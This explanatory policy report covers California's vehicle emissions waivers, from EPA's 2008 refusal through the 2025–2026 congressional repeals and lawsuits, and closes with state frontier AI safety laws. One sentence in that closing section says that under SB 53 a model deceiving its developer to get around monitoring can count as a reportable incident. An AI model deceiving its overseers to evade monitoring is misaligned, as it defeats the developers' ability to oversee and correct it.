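Suppose that in March 2027 the California Air Resources Board adopts a limit on nitrogen oxides from new cars that is half the federal one, starting with the 2032 model year. To make the limit achievable, it allows slightly more carbon monoxide than EPA does. The board compares the health effects of the two changes and determines that its standards as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones.

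In May 2027 the board sends EPA the regulation, its determination and the supporting evidence. EPA publishes a notice in September, holds a hearing in October and accepts written comments until December. A carmaker argues that the necessary catalysts will not be ready in time and submits tests in which three prototypes failed. California submits tests in which two passed. If EPA considers the evidence evenly balanced, the carmaker loses on this point, because it has to show that the limit is probably not feasible. A union argues that the rule will cost jobs in Ohio. EPA may not refuse the waiver for that reason, since job losses in another state are not among the three grounds.

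EPA grants the waiver in June 2029. A two-year wait is not unusually long. California requested a waiver for its heavy-truck emissions limits in January 2022 and received it in January 2025, although the limits were supposed to start with the 2024 model year. Section 209 sets no deadline, so EPA can prevent California from enforcing the first years of a rule by delaying its decision.

Maryland wants the same limits, and EPA has already approved the air quality plan that section 177 requires. In this example, the 2032 model year begins on September 1, 2031. Maryland adopts California's standards in August 2029, and does not need EPA's permission to do so. If it had waited until January 2030, it would have missed the two-year cutoff and could have started no earlier than the 2033 model year. Some legislators wanted an even lower limit on nitrogen oxides for cars sold in Baltimore, but Maryland's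 standards must be identical to California's.

From September 2031, a carmaker can build one version of each model for California and Maryland and another for states that follow the federal standards. It can also sell a single version everywhere if that version meets both California's limit on nitrogen oxides and the federal limit on carbon monoxide.

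## What the emissions waiver produced

Over half a century, EPA's waivers for California have come to affect much of the national car market. In the 2026 ruling *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Howell cited the California Air Resources Board's estimate that states following its standards accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-vehicle registrations and 25.4 percent of new heavy-vehicle registrations. Cars became far cleaner over the same period, but federal standards were also tightening, so only part of the improvement can be due to the waiver.

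### From California to the rest of the country

Federal rules have often followed California's, as Senator Murphy predicted in 1967. According to Howell, the first federal emission standards were "largely borrowed from California." Howell also notes that in 1988 California became the first government to require on-board diagnostics, devices that monitor a car's emission controls, two years before Congress required them nationwide.

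The first example is weak evidence of the waiver's effects because California wrote those early standards before Congress preempted the states, and so needed no waiver for them. The diagnostics rule is better evidence, although Congress might have acted anyway.

The low-emission vehicle program that California adopted in 1990 makes a stronger case. The fullest account is in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a review that Congress ordered at the urging of Senator Kit Bond of Missouri. Bond, a critic of the waiver, said that California's demands had led the country's largest maker of lawn mower engines to threaten to move 22,000 jobs overseas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenge to State’s Clean-Air Rules Rebuffed*.

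The 1990 program limited the average emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sold in California, and lowered the limit every year from 1994 to 2003. Manufacturers said they could not meet the standards in time. The board itself expected them to need electrically heated catalysts and perhaps new fuels. Instead, engineers developed catalysts that tolerated more heat and could be mounted closer to the engine, where they warmed up faster. Gasoline cars became cleaner than either the manufacturers or the board had thought possible.

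Several northeastern states moved to copy California's program, which worried carmakers. Under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, the next round of federal standards could not begin until the 2004 model year, so EPA had no stricter national rule to offer as an alternative. In 1993 the carmakers volunteered to sell cleaner cars in the 49 states outside California if the northeastern states gave up the program, especially its electric car requirement. After more than four years of negotiation, EPA completed the deal in 1998. The cleaner cars reached the Northeast in the 1999 model year and the rest of the country in 2001.

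Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the electric car requirement and California's standards for medium-duty vehicles. EPA nevertheless calculated that the deal would reduce pollution in the Northeast more than if every state there had copied California, because it would start sooner and cover cars that people brought in from other regions.

A national rule therefore worked better than a regional one, but the National Research Council thought manufacturers would never have offered the national one without California's program and other states' right to copy it. This view is persuasive because the law did not otherwise require them to do anything before 2004. The waiver and section 177 together can reasonably be credited with three to five years of cleaner new cars outside California.

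EPA's 2004 Tier 2 standards then borrowed the fleet average, the choice of emission categories and the reliance on low-sulfur gasoline. The review's committee judged that California's program was the main reason Tier 2 was stricter than it would otherwise have been, but it did not try to measure the effect.

EPA usually regulated heavy diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines before California did. The National Research Council found the California program "beneficial overall" for air quality and recommended that it continue.

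### How much the waiver added

*Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, a 2023 paper by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, estimates that emission standards of any kind account for between half and all of the fall in pollution per mile from new American vehicles. New vehicles emit over 99 percent less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides per mile than they did before regulation. Average carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 in 2020.

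A study of the earliest standards compared California with the rest of the country. California limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from the 1966 model year, and the federal government followed from 1968. The data came from tests of about 1,000 used cars in five cities. Emissions of both pollutants had been fairly flat, then fell in California's cars from 1966 and in other cars from 1968. Nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which neither government yet limited, did not fall. The study's preferred estimate implies that tightening a standard by 10 percent cut emissions by about 8 percent. However, the sample was small, and the California comparison for hydrocarbons alone was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the standard had no effect.

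For later standards, Jacobsen and colleagues mostly compared cars with light trucks. The limits for the two changed by different amounts, and the study again found that emissions changed in line with the limits. Gasoline prices and fuel economy standards did not explain the pattern.

This is good evidence that emission standards work, but it does not separate California's contribution from Washington's. The federal limits suggest that national standards alone would have achieved most of the reduction. By the 1981 model year, the limits for new cars were about 96 percent below the uncontrolled level for carbon monoxide, 95 percent for hydrocarbons and 71 percent for nitrogen oxides. California adopted its low-emission program nine years later. Its earlier rules may have made the federal limits easier to write and meet, but nobody has measured by how much.

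The waiver's main effect outside California was probably to bring in national standards sooner. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that introducing Tier 2 one year earlier would have produced a net gain of $20 billion to $30 billion. The 1998 deal set different limits, so the figure does not apply to it directly, but it gives a sense of how much a few years can be worth, even if the country would eventually have adopted the same rules.

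The waiver had a more direct effect inside California, because the state often tightened its standards earlier and further than EPA. But the gap has not always been large. For the 2006 review, some people told the committee that the state and federal standards for cars were practically equivalent, while others thought the difference still mattered, mainly because of electric cars.

### Electric car targets and the cost of a second standard

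The 1990 program also required large manufacturers to make 2 percent of their new cars for California emission-free by the 1998 model year, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003. At the time, only battery cars could qualify. The board expected that by 2000 a battery car would cost about as much as a gasoline car, plus $1,350 for the batteries. In 1994 it raised its estimate of the extra cost to between $5,000 and $10,000. By 2000 its staff estimated the extra cost at about $20,000 for a car that could use the freeway.

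The board relaxed the targets four times:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the requirement for model years 1998 to 2002 after experts reported that suitable batteries would not be ready |
| 1998 | Let manufacturers meet part of the 2003 target with extremely clean gasoline cars |
| 2001 | Let large manufacturers meet another 20 percent of their obligation with advanced vehicles such as hybrids |
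| 2003 | Offered large manufacturers the option of building about 250 fuel-cell cars among them by 2008, and delayed the start to 2005 |

The last change settled a lawsuit in which carmakers and dealers argued that the federal ban on state fuel economy rules preempted the requirement. A federal judge had blocked the requirement in 2002.

General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion over several years developing emission-free cars, compared with about $6.5 billion on all research and development in 2004. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that the electric car policy appeared to have failed, although its battery research had helped hybrids. The council contrasted the electric car quota with the rest of the program, which set a limit and left engineers to work out how to meet it.

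That verdict now looks premature. Manufacturers have since sold millions of battery cars, so the board was right about the technology in 1990 but badly wrong about the timing. In 2003 it was wrong about the technology too, when it saw no viable path to a mass-market battery car and expected fuel cells to succeed instead.

The board could at least correct itself quickly, by voting at a public meeting, whereas EPA had historically revised its vehicle standards only when Congress directed or authorized it to. But frequent revision also made the targets uncertain, and the board's own staff warned in 2000 that this uncertainty was holding back the market for electric cars.

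Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost of the second set of standards. Manufacturers guard their cost data, and they often spread the expense of emission controls across all their models or absorb it in lower profits. The National Research Council called for a comprehensive study because existing estimates varied so much. In 1993, manufacturers offered to clean up cars in 49 states to avoid the second set of standards, which may be the best evidence that the burden is substantial. EPA added to the uncertainty by deciding waivers slowly, sometimes after the vehicles were already on sale.

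### How a strict state rule can lead to dirtier cars elsewhere

Federal fuel economy standards apply to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sells nationwide, which creates a problem for any state that sets a stricter limit on greenhouse gases.

Suppose a carmaker sells 40 percent of its cars in strict states, and its national fleet just meets a federal standard equivalent to an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. The strict states then require an average of 270. The carmaker can let its cars in the other states average 320 and still meet the federal standard, because 40 percent of 270 plus 60 percent of 320 is 300. The strict states get cleaner new cars but the national average stays the same, an effect economists call leakage.

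*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) estimated how large the leakage would be if a group of states adopted the greenhouse gas limits that followed California's 2002 law. The paper simulated the car market from 2009 to 2020, with seven manufacturers setting prices and fuel economy to maximize profit and buyers choosing among new and used cars. The adopting states made up 41.5 percent of the market.

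Dirtier new cars in the other states offset about 65 percent of the savings from new cars in the adopting states. Higher new-car prices also led people to keep old cars longer, which offset another 5 percent. Saving a gallon of gasoline through the state standards cost $7.77, compared with $4.52 through a tighter federal standard that saved the same amount. In the published version, Goulder and colleagues (2012) reported that counting the offsets roughly doubled the cost per ton of emissions avoided.

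Better technology did not solve the leakage problem, because a more efficient engine invented to meet California's limits would also make the federal average easier to meet. Manufacturers could use the engine in every state, but they could then sell more large cars. Leakage fell mainly when the state limit was so strict that the federal one no longer constrained some manufacturers. Leakage was about 53 percent with a state limit that rose to 50 miles per gallon by 2020.

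These are predictions about a policy that never took full effect. In May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the national standards to match the states' goals, and the states agreed to halt their own effort. Goulder and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would largely prevent leakage between states.

The result also depends on the form of the federal rule. Until the late 1990s, federal smog standards set a maximum for every vehicle in a class, so selling a cleaner car in California did not let a manufacturer sell a dirtier one in Ohio. The leakage estimate therefore doesn't cast doubt on the gains from California's early smog rules. Goulder and Stavins note that a federal price on emissions would also avoid leakage, because a manufacturer would pay for each extra ton wherever it sold the car.

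### Taking turns, and who gets a vote

In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, Carlson (2008), a law professor at UCLA, views the division of power more favorably. Carlson uses "iterative federalism" to mean an arrangement in which Congress designates one state to regulate alongside the federal agency, and the two then take turns building on each other's rules. In the low-emission program, for example, California acted in 1990, and the national deal followed in 1998. That year the board proposed a stricter second round that relied on the catalysts manufacturers had developed for the first. EPA's Tier 2 standards drew on the same advances.

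Letting only one state write its own standards spares manufacturers fifty sets of rules and also limits the damage from a mistake. When the electric car targets proved unrealistic, most of the country's car market was unaffected.

That protection weakens as more states copy California. The state had only about 11 percent of the national car market in the 2009 simulation, so an experiment confined to it would be fairly small, but one that covers 40 percent of new cars is not. Wider adoption also reduces leakage, however, because manufacturers have fewer places to sell their dirtier cars. In the simulation, the cost of saving a gallon fell from $9.67 with California alone to $2.99 if every state took part. A greenhouse gas rule that covers few enough cars to be a safe experiment may therefore achieve little nationally, at least while those cars also count toward a federal average.

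Critics object that California in effect makes policy for people who cannot vote there, and the state's own procedures give them some support. The National Research Council found that the California Air Resources Board routinely counted only the costs and effects of its standards within California, while EPA counted them for the whole country, so a rule could look worthwhile to the board even if it suited other states badly. Northeastern states and manufacturers, for example, went to court over whether states could require electric cars designed for California when the batteries might not work properly in a northern winter.

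The objection is weaker for states that chose California's standards, since they can return to the federal ones. Four of them kept California's rules rather than accept a national compromise, which suggests that California had not imposed the rules on them. The objection is stronger for drivers in states that never adopted the standards. If manufacturers spread their costs across every model, a buyer in Ohio may help pay for a rule that no Ohio official approved. The same buyer may also get a cleaner car, as happened after 1998, but that benefit depended on a deal among manufacturers, EPA and other states.

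The 2006 committee considered giving EPA a larger role in other states' decisions to adopt California's standards. One option was for EPA to publish nonbinding advice on whether a standard raised new problems in the adopting state. The other would have let EPA reject an adoption in limited circumstances, with automatic approval if it did not reject the adoption within 18 months. The committee could not agree which option would work better.

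## How emissions waivers are denied, withdrawn and repealed

EPA has refused California a waiver outright only once, in 2008. It has also withdrawn a waiver it had granted, and in 2025 Congress began repealing waivers by law. Any of these actions can stop the state from enforcing its rules. Most of the disputes grew out of California's attempts to limit greenhouse gases from cars.

### The refusal of 2008

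In December 2005 California asked for a waiver for the greenhouse gas limits it had set under its 2002 law. EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, announced two years later that he was refusing it, and he published his reasons in March 2008. He found that California did not need the limits "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions." He thought Congress had made the exception for local smog, and that global warming would not affect California differently enough from the rest of the country to qualify.

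Congress made the exception for two reasons, California's unusual local conditions and its value as a testing ground for the rest of the country. This reading fits the first reason but fits the second badly, because a state that may address only its own peculiar problems cannot do much testing for others. Johnson also departed from EPA's usual practice of asking whether California needed its own vehicle program, rather than whether it needed each standard in it.

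President Obama asked EPA to reconsider in January 2009, and it granted the waiver that July. EPA went back to its usual practice but also considered the greenhouse gas limits on their own. It found that opponents had not rebutted evidence about the effects of climate change on California's ozone, water supply and wildfires. Car dealers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2011 without deciding whether the waiver was lawful. By then the 2009 agreement on tighter national standards had made the waiver less important.

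### Withdrawal and restoration

In 2013 EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, a package of smog limits, greenhouse gas limits and a requirement to sell zero-emission cars. The first Trump administration proposed in August 2018 to withdraw the waiver for the last two parts, and did so in September 2019. EPA had never before withdrawn a waiver.

EPA's first main reason was Johnson's argument about need. Its second was that the separate federal ban on state fuel economy rules preempted California's limits, so EPA could not properly grant them a waiver. EPA also announced that section 177 did not allow other states to copy California's greenhouse gas standards.

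Section 209 has no provision for withdrawing a waiver, so EPA had to claim an implied power to reconsider its own decisions. That power would make every waiver less valuable, because manufacturers plan models years ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen responded to the withdrawal by signing agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner fleets and expected more buyers to want electric cars.

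EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. It now said that it could reconsider a waiver only in narrow circumstances, such as a factual error or a change in conditions, and that the fuel economy law was not one of the three grounds for refusing one. The states' lawsuit over the 2019 withdrawal never reached a ruling, so no court has decided whether EPA can withdraw a waiver. At a hearing in August 2026, EPA's lawyer said that section 209(b), the waiver provision, controls the process. If that is right, EPA would presumably have to hold a hearing and find that one of the three grounds applied before withdrawing a waiver.

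### Equal sovereignty and the right to sue

Ohio and sixteen other states challenged the restored waiver in *Ohio v. EPA*. They argued that the Constitution makes the states equal sovereigns, so Congress may not take a lawmaking power from 49 states and leave it with one. They relied mainly on *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting laws.

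The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in April 2024. The Constitution requires Congress to treat states alike in particular matters, such as import duties and the regulation of ports, but it has no such rule for interstate commerce in general. Congress has often treated states differently when regulating commerce. Nobody disputed that Congress could have preempted all fifty states. Even if Ohio had won, it might not have gained the power to regulate cars, since a court could have made the states equal by ending California's exception. The Supreme Court declined in December 2024 to review this part of the case, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling on equal sovereignty still stands.

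Fuel producers made a different claim, that the Clean Air Act did not authorize a waiver for greenhouse gas limits. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that claim because the producers lacked standing, which requires a company suing in federal court to show that a ruling in its favor would probably remedy some harm it has suffered. The judges saw no evidence that carmakers, who need years to change their plans, would build more gasoline cars in the relevant model years without the waiver.

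In June 2025, the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, holding only that the fuel producers could sue. It reasoned that ending California's rules would probably relieve "at least some" of their losses. The ruling still matters for future waivers, because carmakers have sometimes preferred to settle with California, and fuel producers have much less reason to.

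The case then went back to the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly postponed it. In March 2026 EPA asked for more time because it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary. Nearly two decades after the 2008 refusal, no appeals court has decided whether California may have a waiver for greenhouse gases.

### How Congress repealed three waivers

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress then generally has 60 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which cancels the rule if the president signs it. Thirty senators can force a resolution out of committee after 20 days, and Senate debate may last no more than ten hours. Opponents therefore cannot filibuster, so the resolution can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs.

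The Act excludes any "rule of particular applicability," which is one that applies to a named party and its circumstances. It also does not cover orders, which are agency decisions that resolve an individual case or grant permission. EPA had always treated waivers as orders. When it granted the 2009 waiver, it explained that it was applying existing law to one state's request and that any effect on manufacturers or other states came from other laws.

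In February 2025 EPA nevertheless sent Congress three recent waivers, describing them as rules. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recommended using the Act against EPA's "quasi-regulatory actions" in its 2023 policy guide. The three waivers covered:

- **Advanced Clean Cars II**, which included an end to sales of new conventional gasoline cars by 2035;
- **Advanced Clean Trucks**, under which zero-emission models had to reach 40 to 75 percent of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck;
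- **the Omnibus rule**, which cut the limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks by three-quarters for the 2024 model year and by 90 percent for 2027.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on what the Act covers, concluded in March 2025 that the waivers were orders. It added that even if they were rules, they would be rules of particular applicability, because each concerned one state and one program. GAO had asked EPA why it was submitting documents in which EPA had said the Act did not apply, and EPA never explained. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, agreed with GAO.

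The House passed the three resolutions anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several Republican senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so on May 21 the Senate approved a point of order about which resolutions qualify for the fast procedure. A resolution now qualifies if it meets the Act's procedural requirements or if GAO has found that the agency's action was a rule, so GAO's opinion could no longer block the vote. The Senate passed all three resolutions by narrow majorities, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

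GAO's reading is much stronger than the argument for treating waivers as rules, because the Act's exclusion depends on whom a decision addresses, not on how many people it affects. The opposing argument is that a waiver can change what manufacturers must sell in a third or more of the national market, which looks more like general policy than a permit for one applicant.

#### Why repeal lasts longer than withdrawal

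Once Congress has disapproved a rule, the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law allows it. EPA withdrew part of the 2013 waiver in 2019, and a new administration restored it less than three years later without asking Congress. A future EPA cannot restore the three waivers that Congress repealed without such a law.

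The Act does not define "substantially the same," so nobody knows how different a new waiver would have to be. Suppose California adopts the truck program again, with each sales target five percentage points lower. Opponents would say that EPA was approving the same kind of sales quota, while California would point to the new numbers and evidence. A manufacturer could hardly plan a new engine around a waiver that a court might void for being too similar to the repealed one.

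### The lawsuit over the 2025 repeals

California and ten other states sued in the Northern District of California on the day the president signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's page on *California v. United States*, the states argue that EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext for using the Act, and that the repeals violate the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government.

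The states' largest obstacle is section 805 of the Act, which bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission." The U.S. House of Representatives, in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025), argued that this bars the states' claims, including those they describe as constitutional. It also argued that courts may not review the Senate's decision to use the fast procedure, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules.

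The House's second argument is strong. Whether or not the waivers were rules, majorities in both chambers voted to end them and the president signed the resolutions, which is all the Constitution requires to make a law. The filibuster is only a rule of Senate procedure. The states can reply that Congress used a statute for canceling rules, and that a resolution disapproving a "rule" cancels nothing if no rule existed. That would be a technical ground for defeating resolutions that were clearly meant to end the waivers.

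The judge, Haywood Gilliam, also seemed doubtful. At a hearing in February 2026, he said some claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*, 2026). He was referring to *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that applied section 805 to a claim that an agency and Congress had not followed the Act's steps.

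Much of the case so far has been about who may take part. Gilliam refused in December 2025 to let Texas and several trade groups join the defense, because the federal government would represent their interests. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed him. It held that three groups representing carmakers and dealers had a right to join, and told him to reconsider the requests of six others. The Climate Litigation Database listed no decision on the merits by late October 2026.

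### Older waivers and Judge Howell's injunction

The Act's 60-day period starts when Congress receives a rule, so a rule that an agency never submitted could remain open to repeal for many years. EPA had not submitted any waivers before 2025, so all of them were potentially at risk. On June 12, 2026, one year after the first repeals, EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one that was seventeen years old, and it sent another two in July.

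| Sent to Congress | Waivers, with the year EPA granted them | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advanced Clean Trucks (2023), Advanced Clean Cars II (2025), Omnibus rule (2025) | Repealed in June 2025; the states' lawsuit is pending |
| June 2026 | Greenhouse gas limits (2009), Advanced Clean Cars (2013), its restoration (2022), small engines such as lawn mowers (2025) | Court ordered EPA to withdraw or correct its reclassifications; EPA appealed |
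| July 2026 | Ships at berth (2023), harbor craft (2025) | Court ruled against EPA, but both chambers voted for repeal; awaiting the president's signature |

California sued in Washington, D.C., ten days after the June submission. Congress had not yet voted on any of the four waivers, so the state could ask the court to correct an agency's action without asking it to set aside a law.

EPA argued that section 805 barred this case as well. Its lawyers also said the agency had only sent Congress a report and had not reclassified anything. Judge Howell compared that report with the waivers. Each waiver stated that the Act "does not apply because this action is not a rule." EPA's forms later called each one a "Final Rule" and gave its proposed effective date as "N/A," although under the Act agencies are supposed to submit rules before they take effect.

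Howell accused EPA of asking her to engage in "Orwellian doublethink." She reasoned that the agency had either changed the legal status of the waivers, a decision courts can review, or told Congress something it did not believe. She chose the first to avoid accusing the agency of misleading Congress. Section 805 did not protect that decision, because an agency cannot escape review just by saying that a statute allows none.

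On September 2, 2026, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which means she thought California was likely to win but had not made a final decision in the case. Shepardson reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (2026) that she told EPA to do everything "within the agency's control" to restore the position that existed before June. According to the California Attorney General, EPA must withdraw or correct the reclassifications and may not give them any effect.

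California also argued that EPA could use the new label to try to withdraw the waivers itself, without first giving the state notice and a chance to correct any problem. California says it had that protection while the waivers were orders.

The oil industry's position has also changed. In 2009 its trade groups relied on EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule. By the time of the 2013 waiver, the refiners' group AFPM was arguing that waivers were major rules and complaining that calling them orders stopped Congress from acting quickly.

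#### Congress votes anyway

On September 11 Howell also ruled that EPA had improperly sent Congress the two waivers for ships and harbor craft. The administration appealed the first ruling four days later, according to Shepardson's *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (2026). The same week, the House voted to repeal both vessel waivers, as the World Resources Institute noted in a *Statement* (2026).

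The Senate followed on December 3, voting 51 to 46 to repeal the waiver for ships at berth, with Republicans Bill Cassidy and John Curtis opposed, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). The vote on harbor craft was 50 to 39. Both resolutions were awaiting the president's signature on December 7, when gCaptain published *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026).

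The ship rule requires vessels in port to plug into electric power or capture their exhaust. California first adopted it in 2007, and the state's air board credits it with an 80 percent cut in smog-forming emissions from the ships it originally covered, as Stone wrote in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026). The waiver that Congress voted to repeal covers a later expansion to tankers and vehicle carriers, so the earlier requirements may survive. Tugboat operators say the exhaust filters required by the harbor craft rule could cause fires.

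Stone expected California to sue. If the president signs, the state will face the same difficulty as in the Northern District of California, because a judge would have to set aside a law. Howell's rulings were directed at EPA and cannot stop Congress from voting. The rulings may still protect the car and truck waivers if enough senators are unwilling to use the fast procedure for submissions that a court has told EPA to withdraw. The December votes suggest that this reluctance is limited.

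Shepardson wrote that success for the administration would bar California "indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions." That goes further than the Act, which forbids only waivers that are substantially the same as the repealed ones. For greenhouse gases, though, the practical result could be close to that. The 2009 and 2013 waivers cover the state's basic limits for cars, and new limits on the same gases from the same vehicles would be hard to write in a way that nobody could call similar.

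### The truck makers' promises

California had tried to protect its truck rules by getting manufacturers to promise to obey them even if the state lost a waiver. The manufacturers had complained that the rules were too strict and came too soon, and their trade association sued in 2022, arguing that California had not given four years' notice. After nine months of talks, the two sides announced the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023.

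The California Air Resources Board agreed to give more notice and to bring its rules closer to EPA's. In return, the manufacturers promised to meet a list of California rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers," and not to challenge the rules or waivers. One rule on the list required all new medium and heavy trucks sold in the state to be emission-free from the 2036 model year. California never obtained a waiver for that rule and withdrew its request in January 2025.

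After the 2025 repeals, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo sued the board in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, and the federal government joined them (*Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board*, 2025). The companies had reason to want a quick answer because they still needed the board's certification to sell trucks in California, even though Congress had removed the waivers. A seller without certification risks a penalty of up to $48,788 per vehicle.

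The legal question is whether holding a company to its promise counts as an attempt to enforce an emission standard, which section 209 forbids. California can argue that the companies made a bargain and received what they asked for. The stronger argument is that the board used a contract to enforce limits it could not lawfully impose as regulations. The Supreme Court reasoned in the Los Angeles fleet case that an emission limit is a standard whether the government enforces it against sellers or buyers, and it is hard to see why a contract should make a difference. The board was also not acting as a customer, since it was not buying trucks.

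In October 2025 the court granted part of the preliminary injunction the truck makers had requested, barring the board from enforcing the partnership while the case continues. The carmakers' agreements after the 2019 withdrawal had lasted because those companies still wanted to comply. A voluntary agreement is much less useful to a state once the other party wants to leave.

### Preemption without a federal standard

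In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the federal greenhouse gas limits on new vehicles. It argued that section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. The repeal made California's older waivers more important, because no federal limits remained. It also raised the question of whether federal law can stop other states from regulating emissions that the federal government says it cannot regulate.

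The text of Section 209 suggests that it preempts state emission standards even for pollutants that EPA does not limit. It covers "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles subject to that part of the Clean Air Act, and does not require a federal limit on the same pollutant. New cars are still subject to that part because EPA still limits the pollutants that cause smog. Congress wrote a narrower clause for fuel economy, where the ban on state rules depends on a federal standard being in effect. Congress also preempted state vehicle emission standards in 1967, before the first federal limits applied.

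The states' best reply is that if greenhouse gases are outside the Act's vehicle provisions, a state limit on them is arguably not a limit on the "emissions" that section 209 covers. This argument would be awkward for California and its allies, who rely on the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA can answer that "emissions" is broader than any term in section 202(a), so states may be preempted from limiting a gas even if EPA lacks the power to limit it. If a court did side with the states, they would still have to overcome the fuel economy ban.

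When California seeks a new waiver, the repeal makes it easy for the state to determine that its greenhouse gas limits are at least as protective as federal ones, because there are no federal ones. But an EPA that reads section 202(a) to exclude climate change could find California's limits inconsistent with that section and refuse the waiver without reviving Johnson's argument about need.

If preemption survives and California loses its remaining waivers, no government in the United States will be able to limit greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. In *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court would not assume that Congress had, without saying so, left nobody to judge whether a reactor was needed. Judges have less room to avoid such a gap when the statute expressly preempts state rules.

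## The state and federal AI rules to be divided

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a safety statute for frontier models, and the only laws written specifically for them came from three states. The federal government had acted mostly through executive orders and, once, through export controls. Members of both chambers were working on bills that differed widely in how they would treat the state laws.

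### The three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. The governor had not signed it by June, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three bills as enacted by October.

The three laws have much the same design, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on large developers. They aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

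A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses and the results of any risk assessments.

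| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
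| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Filings on ownership | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers and require developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. AEI's review does not include Connecticut, whose SB 5 is partly about employment. Under that law, an employer that gives the state notice of a mass layoff must also disclose whether AI played a part in it.

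The incident rules are narrower than they appear. In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as an incident even without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The publication duties also give companies a lot of discretion over how much detail to disclose. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a short framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules of its own, but Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial agency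 could regulate California software companies as closely as the federal Commerce Department could. No court appears to have ruled yet on any of the three laws.

Illinois has the only audit requirement, and Bullock expects it to weaken over time. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so more lenient auditors will win more business. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define those standards.

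#### When a federal report can replace California's

SB 53 already allows AI developers to meet California's incident-reporting requirements by following federal ones. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, even if it does not require reports to California. To use this option, a developer must tell the office that it will follow the designated federal standards.

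California would still help enforce the rules, because a developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would also violate SB 53. Developers could choose the federal rule only for incident reporting, so they would still have to publish their frameworks and model reports under state law.

### The moratorium and the executive orders

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 was much broader than anything now in the House bills. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, originally for ten years and later, after negotiations, for five. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use, but the moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it blocked.

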